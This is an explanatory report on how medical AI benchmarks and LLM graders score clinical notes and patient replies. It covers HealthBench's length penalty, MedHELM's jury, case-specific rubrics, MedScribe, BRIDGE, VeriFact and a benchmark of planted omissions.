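This check uses macro F1, which calculates F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. Plain accuracy would overstate the grader's performance. If replies met 90% of the criteria, a grader that always answered "met" would be right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47 because it would never identify an unmet criterion.

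### HealthBench Professional and the length penalty

In April 2026 OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, which tests models as assistants to clinicians. Its 525 tasks, chosen from 15,079 candidates, cover three areas of clinicians' work, including writing and documentation. Physicians again wrote the criteria, with the same range of points, and GPT-5.4 does the grading. For its main comparisons OpenAI averages the scores of eight replies to each task, so that one unusually good or bad reply matters less.

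Physicians also wrote replies without AI tools, as a human baseline. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects results, lists their score as 43.7 out of 100. This figure is second-hand, but the page's score for GPT-5.4, 48.1, matches OpenAI's own. The physicians were much closer to the models here than in the 2025 test. However, the two baselines do not measure the same thing because the tasks are different, and the scoring also changed in a way that helps people who write briefly.

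A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so it tends to score higher even if the extra text is of little use to the reader. OpenAI now corrects for this:

adjusted score = raw score − p × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length, subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters over 2,000 and adding 1.47 for every 500 under. For example, a reply of 3,500 characters (about 580 words) with a raw score of 60 is 1,500 characters over, so it loses 3 × 1.47 = 4.41 points and ends with 55.59. A reply of 1,000 characters with the same raw score would gain 2.94 points.

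The other tests use different values of p, and the same 3,500-character reply would lose 8.97 points on HealthBench, 11.76 on Hard and only 0.60 on Consensus. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company set p by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the results. p therefore shows how many points extra text tends to earn, which is a lot on Hard, with its long lists of detailed criteria, and almost nothing on Consensus, where the question is often whether the reply did one essential thing. OpenAI does not tell the models about the penalty.

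### Scores in 2026

OpenAI reports these scores in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their testing. The table combines scores from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The first number is the length-adjusted score, and the number in brackets is the raw score. GPT-6 Astra is the strongest of the three GPT-6 models, and Sol and Luna are cheaper.

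| Model | Professional | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 (51.0) | 57.7 (63.1) | 34.7 (41.6) | 95.6 (96.0) |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 (48.0) | 50.9 (64.2) | 25.4 (41.4) | 95.0 (95.8) |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 (57.2) | 56.5 (58.4) | 31.5 (33.8) | 95.6 (95.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 (64.1) | 57.0 (55.6) | 33.1 (31.1) | 95.5 (95.3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 (68.2) | 58.3 (56.9) | 36.6 (34.2) | 95.5 (95.4) |
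| GPT-6 Sol | 60.8 (59.5) | 53.2 (47.1) | 30.1 (22.1) | 96.2 (95.8) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.8 (61.2) | 54.5 (50.0) | 31.4 (25.4) | 95.9 (95.6) |

Raw HealthBench scores are not comparable with adjusted ones. GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score in the table, 64.2, but the lowest adjusted score. Its replies averaged 4,222 characters, against 1,760 for GPT-6 Astra, and the length penalty took off 13.3 points. Comparing GPT-5.1's raw score with Astra's adjusted 58.3 would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had become worse. When both scores are adjusted, Astra leads by 7.4 points.

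The same mistake is easy to make with o3's raw 2025 score of 60%. OpenAI has since updated its HealthBench software and recalculated earlier models' scores, which further complicates the comparison.

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted HealthBench score rose by 0.6 points and the Hard score by 1.9, but the Professional score rose by 18.5. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that the remaining differences reflect flaws in the rubrics and grading more than the quality of the replies. It recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress. Reply length may also help explain the small HealthBench gain. GPT-5.1 earned 64.2 raw points with very long replies, so a 2,000-character reply probably doesn't have room to earn all the available points.

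Scores on Consensus have stayed at about 95 since GPT-5. Models still miss about one point in twenty on behaviours that several physicians considered critical, in conversations that physicians and a language model wrote with those behaviours in mind.

Faster models can do much worse. GPT-5.5 Instant, which does little reasoning before it answers, scored 38.4 on Professional in May 2026, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5 and 43.7 for the physicians. The score of a company's best model may not apply to the model a particular patient uses.

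For rival models, the most direct comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement. These are the adjusted Professional scores:

| Model | Developer | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4, later corrected to 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4 |
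| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1 |

OpenAI ran the Claude tests itself. When Fable 5.1 refused a request, OpenAI used an answer from the weaker Opus 5, so the score of 58.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers. Astra's score was corrected after a test was found to be misconfigured.

Small gaps in this table could be due to chance. In Inspect Evals' runs on 250 HealthBench conversations, the standard error was about 1.9 points. If scores on the Professional tasks vary about as much, 525 tasks would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, larger than the 0.4-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these scores date from September 2026 or earlier. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November.

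OpenAI's system cards give only one Professional score for all 525 tasks, so they do not show how well any model did on writing and documentation. The 18.5-point rise since GPT-5 could have come mostly from better answers to clinical questions. Anyone choosing a model to draft notes or letters would need a separate score for writing and documentation.

### Mental health

OpenAI published MentalHealthBench in September 2026, and more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, which left out most of the ordinary conversations people have about stress or relationships. The benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, according to a brief Chinese news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench*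 (2026). By October, OpenAI's updated system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), had a section on it alongside HealthBench.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI built these tests and also sells models that are scored on them. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how the company uses both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional to measure its progress. A team that tracks a score for a year will tend to produce models that do well on it, whether or not patients get better answers. A developer also has an interest in declaring that a test has reached its ceiling just as its own scores stop rising. OpenAI supports its preference for HealthBench Professional by noting that gains on it have accompanied gains on the company's other internal tests, which outsiders cannot see.

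There are good answers to part of this objection. Physicians wrote the criteria, and the tests are public, so others can run them. OpenAI's own table also shows Claude Fable 5 level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's flagship until that month. But public rubrics can end up in the text used to train later models.

The second objection concerns the grader. Inspect Evals offers the most useful evidence here, because its maintainers reran the tests with GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older grader than OpenAI's. These are raw scores, in percent, for three older models:

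| Model | HealthBench, original | HealthBench, rerun | Hard, original | Hard, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 46.6 | 19 | 24.3 |
| o1 | 42 | 39.8 | 8 | 18.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 38.7 | 2 | 20.5 |

In the rerun, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 17 points to about 8 on HealthBench, and from 17 to about 6 on Hard, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved ahead of o1. On Consensus, the error rates of all three models roughly doubled, from 8–12% to about 20%. A grader that makes random mistakes would have this effect, since it takes points from good replies and gives points to bad ones. The rerun also used only 250 conversations from each test and a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the grader may not explain the whole difference.

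The maintainers had compared three small graders' agreement with physicians and found no statistically significant difference, but GPT-4.1 was not one of them. In practice, two scores are comparable only if the same grader produced both.

A grader may also favour replies that resemble its own, which matters when GPT-5.4 marks both GPT and Claude models. Narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for this bias than asking which reply is better, but they do not remove it, because many criteria need judgement. One remedy is to use graders from several companies, as *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) does for a set of mental health conversations that clinicians selected from HealthBench and checked.

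HealthBench can give a reply credit for asking Anna about her medicines, but because the conversation is invented, it cannot show whether she would answer or what the model would do with the answer. A real patient may also describe her symptoms badly or ask about the wrong one. Invented cases do let testers include as many rare emergencies as they need and publish every conversation.

Simulated users can at least keep the conversation going. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models, and published the results in August 2026. It used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to the companies' chatbots. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play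 about suicide. But a simulated user only does what its designers thought of, so trials with members of the public are also necessary.

Medical practice also differs between countries. A British doctor might want the chatbot to send Anna to the NHS 111 helpline, which an American physician would be unlikely to put in a rubric. HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries, and its largest theme tests whether replies suit local conditions. But the number of countries does not show how many criteria came from each, and a criterion from one physician reflects that physician's habits. The Consensus criteria are less likely to reflect one person's habits because several physicians agreed on them. However, OpenAI's recent models all score about 95 on these criteria, so they now distinguish least between models.

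The length penalty addresses the complaint that HealthBench rewards long replies, but it has three weaknesses. OpenAI fitted it to its own models, and extra text may earn Claude or Gemini more or fewer points than it earns GPT. The penalty works poorly for very short replies. GPT-6 Sol averaged only 974 characters on Hard, and 8 of its 30.1 points there are a bonus for brevity. OpenAI acknowledges that such replies are shorter than those it used to set the penalty. The rate is the same for every task within a test, although a discharge summary may need 4,000 characters and a message about a normal blood test only 200.

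## Test suites covering many clinical tasks

HealthBench combines many tasks into one score, so a high score does not show that a model writes good notes. A test suite has a separate dataset for each kind of work. In one medical suite, language models score about 0.8 out of 1 on clinical notes, while in another the best model scores less than 50 out of 100. Much of the difference comes from which tasks the researchers choose and how they mark them.

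### MedHELM's map of medical work

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite that Stanford University built with partners including Microsoft and eHealth Africa Clinics in Nigeria. The researchers drafted a list of 98 tasks that medical staff do, in 21 subcategories. They then asked 29 practising clinicians to sort the subcategories into five broad categories, and the clinicians' sorting matched the researchers' for 96.7% of them. The clinicians rated the list's coverage 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments, and the researchers expanded the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

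Two of the five categories cover writing clinical notes and communicating with patients. The other three cover clinical decision support, medical research assistance, and administration. According to an earlier preprint (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), 26 of the 29 clinicians worked at Stanford, so the list of tasks may suit a large American teaching hospital better than a small rural practice. The clinicians judged only this list. The researchers chose the datasets to represent the tasks, and 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one dataset.

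These are the datasets for the two categories that concern notes and patients:

| Subcategory | Dataset | What the model does | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting patient visits | DischargeMe | Writes discharge instructions or a summary of the hospital stay | Real hospital records |
| | MIMIC-BHC | Summarises the hospital stay from a discharge note | Real hospital records |
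| | ACI-Bench | Writes a note from a conversation | Acted or scripted visits |
| Recording procedures | MTSamples Procedures | Writes up an operation | Transcribed sample reports |
| Documenting diagnostic reports | MIMIC-RRS | Writes the conclusion of a radiology report | Real hospital records |
| Documenting care plans | NoteExtract | Rearranges a health worker's note into a fixed format | Real care plans |
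| Providing patient education | MedicationQA | Answers a question about a medicine | Questions from the public |
| Delivering care instructions | PatientInstruct | Writes instructions for after a procedure | Real hospital records |
| Patient–provider messaging | MedDialog | Sums up an online consultation in one sentence | Real online consultations |
| | MedConfInfo | Decides whether a teenager's note holds information to keep from parents | Real clinic notes |
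| | ProxySender | Decides whether someone other than the patient wrote a message | Real portal messages |
| | PrivacyDetection | Decides whether a message reveals confidential information | Real portal messages |
| Enhancing understanding | MEDIQA | Answers a health question | Questions from the public |
| Supporting patients | MentalHealth | Writes a counsellor's reply | Simulated conversations |

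Only ACI-Bench tests whether a model can write a clinical note from a conversation, as an AI scribe does. None of the messaging datasets includes writing a reply to a portal message. Three of them require only a yes-or-no judgment, so a model could do well on "patient–provider messaging" without being able to answer Anna's question about ibuprofen.

Stanford keeps 14 of the suite's 37 datasets private, including NoteExtract, PatientInstruct and the portal messages. This protects patients and keeps the answers out of models' training data. Outsiders can submit a model for testing but cannot inspect the cases.

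### Two sample tasks

In one example from MIMIC-RRS, the model receives the "Findings" section of a report on the arteries of a patient's left leg. The findings describe a narrowing of about 90% in the main artery of the thigh. The model must write the "Impression", the short conclusion that other doctors read first. The reference answer lists the narrowing and some milder disease elsewhere in the leg, all of which the model can take from the findings.

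One PatientInstruct sample involves a patient with a similar leg problem. The model receives the diagnosis, the planned procedure to open the artery, the doctor's examination notes and the surgeon's report, and must write instructions for the patient to follow at home. The reference is the surgical team's own instructions, which tell the patient to rest for the remainder of the day and keep the puncture site clean and dry. Some of this advice is general medical knowledge, so a judge cannot check all of it against the patient's record.

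The tasks vary in quality. In MTSamples Procedures, the model is instructed to give "a reasonable treatment plan", but the sample reference answer describes an operation step by step. A model that followed its instructions exactly would produce something quite different from the reference.

### The jury

For the 13 datasets with free-text answers, the researchers used a jury of three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). Each judge receives the source text, the tested model's answer and the reference answer, if there is one, and rates the answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury score is the average of the nine ratings. For NoteExtract, which has no reference answers, a rating for structure replaces completeness. No rating covers empathy, even for MentalHealth, where the tested model has to write as a compassionate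 counsellor.

The researchers told the judges to compare the answer with the reference "when needed". They found that some MIMIC-RRS references contained facts from the patient's record that the model under test had never received. They had GPT-4o mini flag such references, and the jury gave similar average scores whether or not the reference was flagged. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the judges largely ignore the reference. In that case, the faults that Fox and colleagues found in ACI-Bench would have little effect on the scores, but the judges would be relying on their own reading of the conversation.

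All three judges were also among the nine models under test, so each helped to score its own answers. To check whether this affected the rankings, the researchers tried seven three-judge combinations. The results had an average correlation above 0.85, and on 12 of the 13 datasets every combination produced the same best and worst models.

### What an agreement of 0.47 means

Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the models' answers on the same three qualities, with at least two clinicians for each answer. The intraclass correlation between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47, and between pairs of clinicians it was 0.43. The 2026 paper concludes that the jury did better than clinicians agreeing with one another. Its two figures are averages over notes and answers to patients, which the 2025 preprint reports separately:

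| Agreement with clinicians | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Other clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 notes (ACI-Bench) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to health questions (MEDIQA) | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

On notes, the jury agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other. ROUGE-L, which only compares wording, also agreed with clinicians more than the jury did. The samples are too small to be sure of this order. The jury's 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.67 on notes and from 0.10 to 0.69 on all 56 answers. Still, the evidence that the jury can stand in for a clinician comes mostly from the health questions.

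The calculation also makes the agreement look stronger than it is between individual ratings, because these coefficients describe the reliability of two raters' averaged scores. For a single rater, 0.47 corresponds to about 0.31. If the scores follow a bell curve, a jury and a group of clinicians who agree at that level would put two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two clinicians would agree about as often. The jury matches clinicians largely because clinicians differ so much when they give overall marks from 1 to 5.

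A jury like this can still be useful for comparing models over hundreds of answers, because random disagreements tend to cancel out. Shared biases, such as scoring long notes higher, remain. The jury is not suitable for deciding whether one particular note is safe to sign.

The researchers also standardised each rater's scores before comparing them, subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the spread. This removes differences in strictness, so the 0.47 concerns only which answers are better than others. A score of 0.85 could be far too generous without affecting the 0.47.

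### The results, and why they are not error rates

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all have since been replaced. A model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with other models, across all 37 datasets, that it won. The other columns are average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Win rate | Notes | Patient communication | Decision support | Administration |
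|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 66% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
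| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Every model did better on notes and patient communication than on decision support and administration. The researchers suggest that models are well suited to writing, and that administrative work involves data unlike their training text. But the tasks are also scored differently. The jury scored all six note datasets and five of the eight for patient communication, whereas all five administration datasets have right and wrong answers. A judge can give a vague summary 3 out of 5, but a wrong billing code scores zero. The table is therefore a fair guide to which model is better at notes, but a poor guide to whether models are better at notes than at billing.

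The 2025 preprint had 35 datasets. The 2026 version adds two sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, to decision support, where the range rose from 0.61–0.76 to 0.63–0.77. The ranges for notes and patient communication stayed the same. Neither paper tests a model released after February 2025. In mid-2026, CRFM's instructions for loading the live leaderboard still pointed to release 2.0.0, which the preprint cites.

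The jury rates notes and doesn't count errors, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean "85% correct" or "15% errors". Suppose a draft of Anna's note is perfect except that it omits her penicillin allergy, and each judge takes off one point for completeness. The nine ratings add up to 42, for an average of 4.67, which divided by 5 gives 0.93. This note would score higher than any model's average in the table, despite a potentially dangerous omission. The judges might also miss the omission, because language models are poor at spotting what a text leaves out.

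Clarity makes up a third of the score, and the three judges' average ratings for it were between 4.7 and 5.0. Completeness averaged only 3.4 to 3.8. Models that write fluently can therefore score well overall while leaving things out. The average score also doesn't show how faults are spread across the notes. A score of 0.85 could come from 100 notes that each have small defects, or from 81 perfect notes and 19 with the lowest possible rating.

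### A separate rubric for each visit

A rubric written for a single visit can list the facts that the visit's note must contain. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested this approach on 823 cases, of which 736 were segments of real visits and 87 were synthetic. The only product tested was Hyperscribe, which turns audio of a visit into entries in the patient's record. Canvas Medical, the electronic health record company that makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

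Two clinicians wrote a rubric for each case, working separately. Each clinician:

1. read the transcript and the patient's history;
2. compared three to five Hyperscribe notes for the case and picked the best and the worst;
3. wrote criteria, typically about five, and gave each a weight.

A language model then scored the notes against the rubric three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. The score is the weighted share of the criteria that a note meets:

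score = Σ (weight × how far the note meets the criterion, from 0 to 1) / Σ weights × 100

For Anna's visit, a clinician might give 30 points for recording the switch to losartan, 30 for the warning to return if she becomes breathless, 20 for the blood test, 10 for overall completeness and 10 for not repeating what is already in her record. A draft that leaves out the warning and earns half the points for completeness, but full points for the rest, would score 65.

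This shows that the draft dropped the warning, which a rating of 4 for completeness would not. But these rubrics only award points, whereas HealthBench's can also subtract them. If the same draft also reported "no chest pain" when nobody had asked about it, it would still score 65 unless the clinician had written a criterion covering that. Every rubric had to include a criterion on completeness and one on repetition, but did not have to include one on invented statements.

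The accepted rubrics clearly separated good notes from bad ones, with a median gap of 82.9% between the clinician's favorite and least favorite notes. This is partly a result of selection, since clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed the test, and the researchers used 1,646 of those.

Over seven versions of Hyperscribe, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, mostly when the company moved to newer language models. A quarter of the notes from the later versions still scored about 80% or less.

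The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for every case, at a cost of about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. They used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two rubrics ranked the same notes, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, tau was 0.47–0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34–0.44 between a clinician's and o3's. For the last three versions, tau fell to 0.38–0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and was 0.42–0.46 between a clinician's and o3's. A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties.

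Shah and colleagues attribute part of this convergence to a ceiling effect. Once most notes score near 100, their order depends on small differences, so any two rubrics will disagree more. The researchers credit the rest to better rubrics from the model. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so its rubrics stayed the same from one version to the next and only the notes changed. The comparison also makes agreement more likely, because the same scoring model applied every rubric and two of the typical five criteria covered the same subjects. The model's rubrics look good enough for spotting when an update has made a product worse. They are weaker evidence that a model can identify what belongs in a note, and the researchers recommend keeping clinicians' rubrics alongside them.

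### MedScribe

The most current scores for notes come from Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026), a benchmark by a company that tests language models. It has 100 rubrics, written by medical scribes and a physician assistant. Models receive a transcript and a template for a SOAP note, and a language model checks the result against the rubric. These are some of the scores as of 19 November 2026:

| Model | Score |
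|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% |
| o3 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% |

Newer models are clearly better than those of early 2025, but small gaps near the top mean little. Vals AI's judge agreed with the human majority on 80.5% of 180 checks from three samples. Vals AI reports that the judge and trained scribes gave the models similar overall pass rates, which suggests that many of the judge's mistakes cancel out. Longer notes also tended to score higher. GPT-5.1, which lost 13 points on HealthBench when its long replies were penalized for length, finished just ahead of GPT-6 Astra here.

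The transcripts are synthetic. Vals AI had a model write a conversation to fit each of a set of real, de-identified SOAP notes. Its experts guessed right only 39% of the time when trying to tell these from real transcripts. But a conversation written from a note will tend to contain everything in the note, including findings a doctor might not say aloud. In the published sample, the doctor reads out the blood pressure, pulse and temperature, then describes the throat, ears, nose, neck, lungs and skin. The sample does test some things that matter in practice, such as a medicine still on the patient's list that the patient stopped taking in September.

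MedScribe's score of 91% is closer to an error rate than MedHELM's 0.85 because each point corresponds to a specific requirement. But the remaining 9% combines missing facts, formatting faults and mistakes by the judge, and it doesn't measure how many notes would be unsafe.

### BRIDGE

The BRIDGE results are much less encouraging. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 95 models and the best scored 44.8%, although top models score up to 92 on medical exams. The public leaderboard, *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, covered 107 models by April 2026, with Google's Gemma 4 31B first at 46.74.

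BRIDGE has 87 tasks in nine languages, and all the text comes from health records, published case reports or consultations. The best model's 44.8% is an average of very uneven scores, although Medical Economics describes it as meaning that the model handled fewer than half of the tasks. Gemma 4 31B scored above 90 on seven tasks, including 93.8 on predicting deaths in one set of hospital records. It scored 1.22 on assigning detailed diagnosis codes to reports in the CARES dataset, and 0 on coding in another dataset. Many BRIDGE tasks involve picking out exact phrases or codes, which MedHELM's note and communication categories hardly test.

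The tasks closest to this report's subject also have low scores, but for a different reason. DeepSeek R1 tied for first on notes in MedHELM, with 0.85, but scored only 15.55 out of 100 in BRIDGE for summarising hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, the hospital records also used for MedHELM's MIMIC-BHC. The gap probably comes from how the summaries are scored. MedHELM's judges reward any summary that reads as accurate, complete and clear, whereas BRIDGE's scores for written text seem to measure overlap with a single reference answer, which can be low even for a good summary.

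The scores for replying to patients support the same conclusion. On replies from HealthCareMagic, a website where doctors answer questions, the top 15 models, which range from GPT-4o to much smaller open models, all scored between 11 and 15. A score that barely separates such different models probably measures something other than the quality of their advice. The human answers are also an odd standard. In MedHELM's sample from the same website, a doctor tells a patient "you should not be worry regarding rabies". If the score counts words shared with the doctor's answer, a model would lose marks for giving the same reassurance in better English.

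BRIDGE's top 15 also include only four strong proprietary models, which are GPT-4o and three versions of Gemini, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Current models would probably do better at extracting facts and assigning codes, but they might gain much less on summaries and replies, where a good answer can differ greatly from the reference.

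## Can a language model grade clinical text?

Testers use language models as graders mainly because clinicians are slow and expensive. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records, with three clinicians on each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a 30-statement summary. A simple LLM judge can check a clinical note against its transcript for about half a cent.

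There are two main ways to test how well a language model grades clinical text. One is to have clinicians grade the same texts and measure how closely the model agrees with them, ideally compared with how closely the clinicians agree with each other. The other is to insert known errors into notes, then count how many the model finds and how often it flags a sound note. Agreement is the easier test to pass, because if errors are rare, a model that approves everything will agree with clinicians most of the time.

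### Where judges agree with clinicians

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, is a nine-item scale for grading summaries that a model writes from a patient's existing notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how experts adapted it from an older scale for doctors' own notes. Some of the experts came from Epic Systems, which sells health-record software with a built-in AI summary. The items include accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and citations, with written descriptions of the scores. For citations, a summary scores 1 if several are wrong or there are none, and 5 if every statement has a correct citation, prioritised by relevance.

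Croxford and colleagues had language models apply this scale in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025). According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in medicine, a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians, and the median difference between their scores was zero. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians.

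MedHELM's jury reached only 0.47 on its mix of notes and health answers. The texts, raters and scales all differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the written descriptions may have helped. With PDSQI-9, as with MedHELM's ratings, a summary can still get high marks overall after omitting a penicillin allergy.

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, splits a summary of a hospital stay into single claims and searches the patient's record for the facts most relevant to each. A language model then labels each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a model wrote in a summary that a man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nurses' notes, he had the tube for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the claim as not supported.

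*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset, which has 13,070 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement and the majority label counted as correct, with extra clinicians settling three-way splits. VeriFact's best agreement with these labels was 92.7% in the preprint and, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*, 93.2% in the version published in the journal NEJM AI. The clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time.

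These scores don't show that VeriFact is better than a clinician. VeriFact's score measures its agreement with a majority verdict, in which individual mistakes tend to cancel out, while the clinicians' score measures their agreement with other individuals, who also make mistakes. If each clinician chose the correct label 94% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two of them would agree on about 88.5% of statements. Under those assumptions, VeriFact does about as well as one typical clinician, which is impressive for a system running on an open model from 2024.

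The high agreement also depends on the easy cases. In model-written summaries, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time on claims that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", about the rate expected if one of the three clinicians usually chose that label and the other two agreed on a different one. VeriFact also checks only the claims that appear in a summary, so it cannot detect omissions such as a missing allergy.

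### A benchmark with known omissions

Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find what a note leaves out. After their audit found faults in every public reference note they checked, they built their own answer key:

1. The team listed the facts in each transcript, as it had for the audit.
2. A model repaired the reference note until it agreed with the list. This became the "clean" note.
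3. The team made a copy of the clean note with a single change, which removed a fact, added a false one or altered a true one.
4. For the removals, a panel of models from different companies checked that the fact had gone as intended and that the note still read naturally.

This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with a removed fact and 202 with an added or altered one. The main results use 495 pairs from 112 consultations.

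Removing a fact was hard because notes often repeat information. If someone deletes "Takes ramipril 5 mg daily" from the Subjective part of Anna's note, ramipril still appears under Assessment and Plan. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts at complete removal failed the panel's check. The benchmark therefore includes complete removals, cases where part of the fact remains, and cases where the whole fact remains elsewhere in the note.

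The researchers also graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. When two advanced models did this without a written rubric, they agreed barely more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.177. With a rubric, kappa was 0.662, but the rubric may not account for the whole difference, because the second figure comes from a different pair of models and a different set of facts. An independent clinician also used the rubric to grade 12 findings from the team's companion study without seeing the existing grades, matching 9 exactly and differing by one grade on the other 3.

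Fox and colleagues did this work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods the study recommends. Composo therefore benefits if ordinary judges fail and its own approach works. However, the team released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all the judges' verdicts, so others can check the results. They also reported a poor score for the judge in Composo's own product.

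### What the judges found

The researchers had each judge grade the clean note and the altered note separately, and then compared the two grades:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A judge that didn't notice the planted errors would be as likely to give the lower score to the clean note as to the flawed one, so it would get about 0.5. A judge that gave every note the same score would get exactly 0.5, because every pair would be a tie and a tie counts as half. A perfect judge would get 1. The best ordinary judge gave the lower score to the note with the omission in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%, so it got 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

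The eight judge designs combined three choices: whether the judge checked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked it once or combined eight answers. All eight used the same GPT model with its reasoning turned off.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
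|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Unsupported content | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Unsupported content | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsupported content | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported and missing content | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Unsupported and missing content | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
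| Unsupported and missing content | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Unsupported and missing content | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

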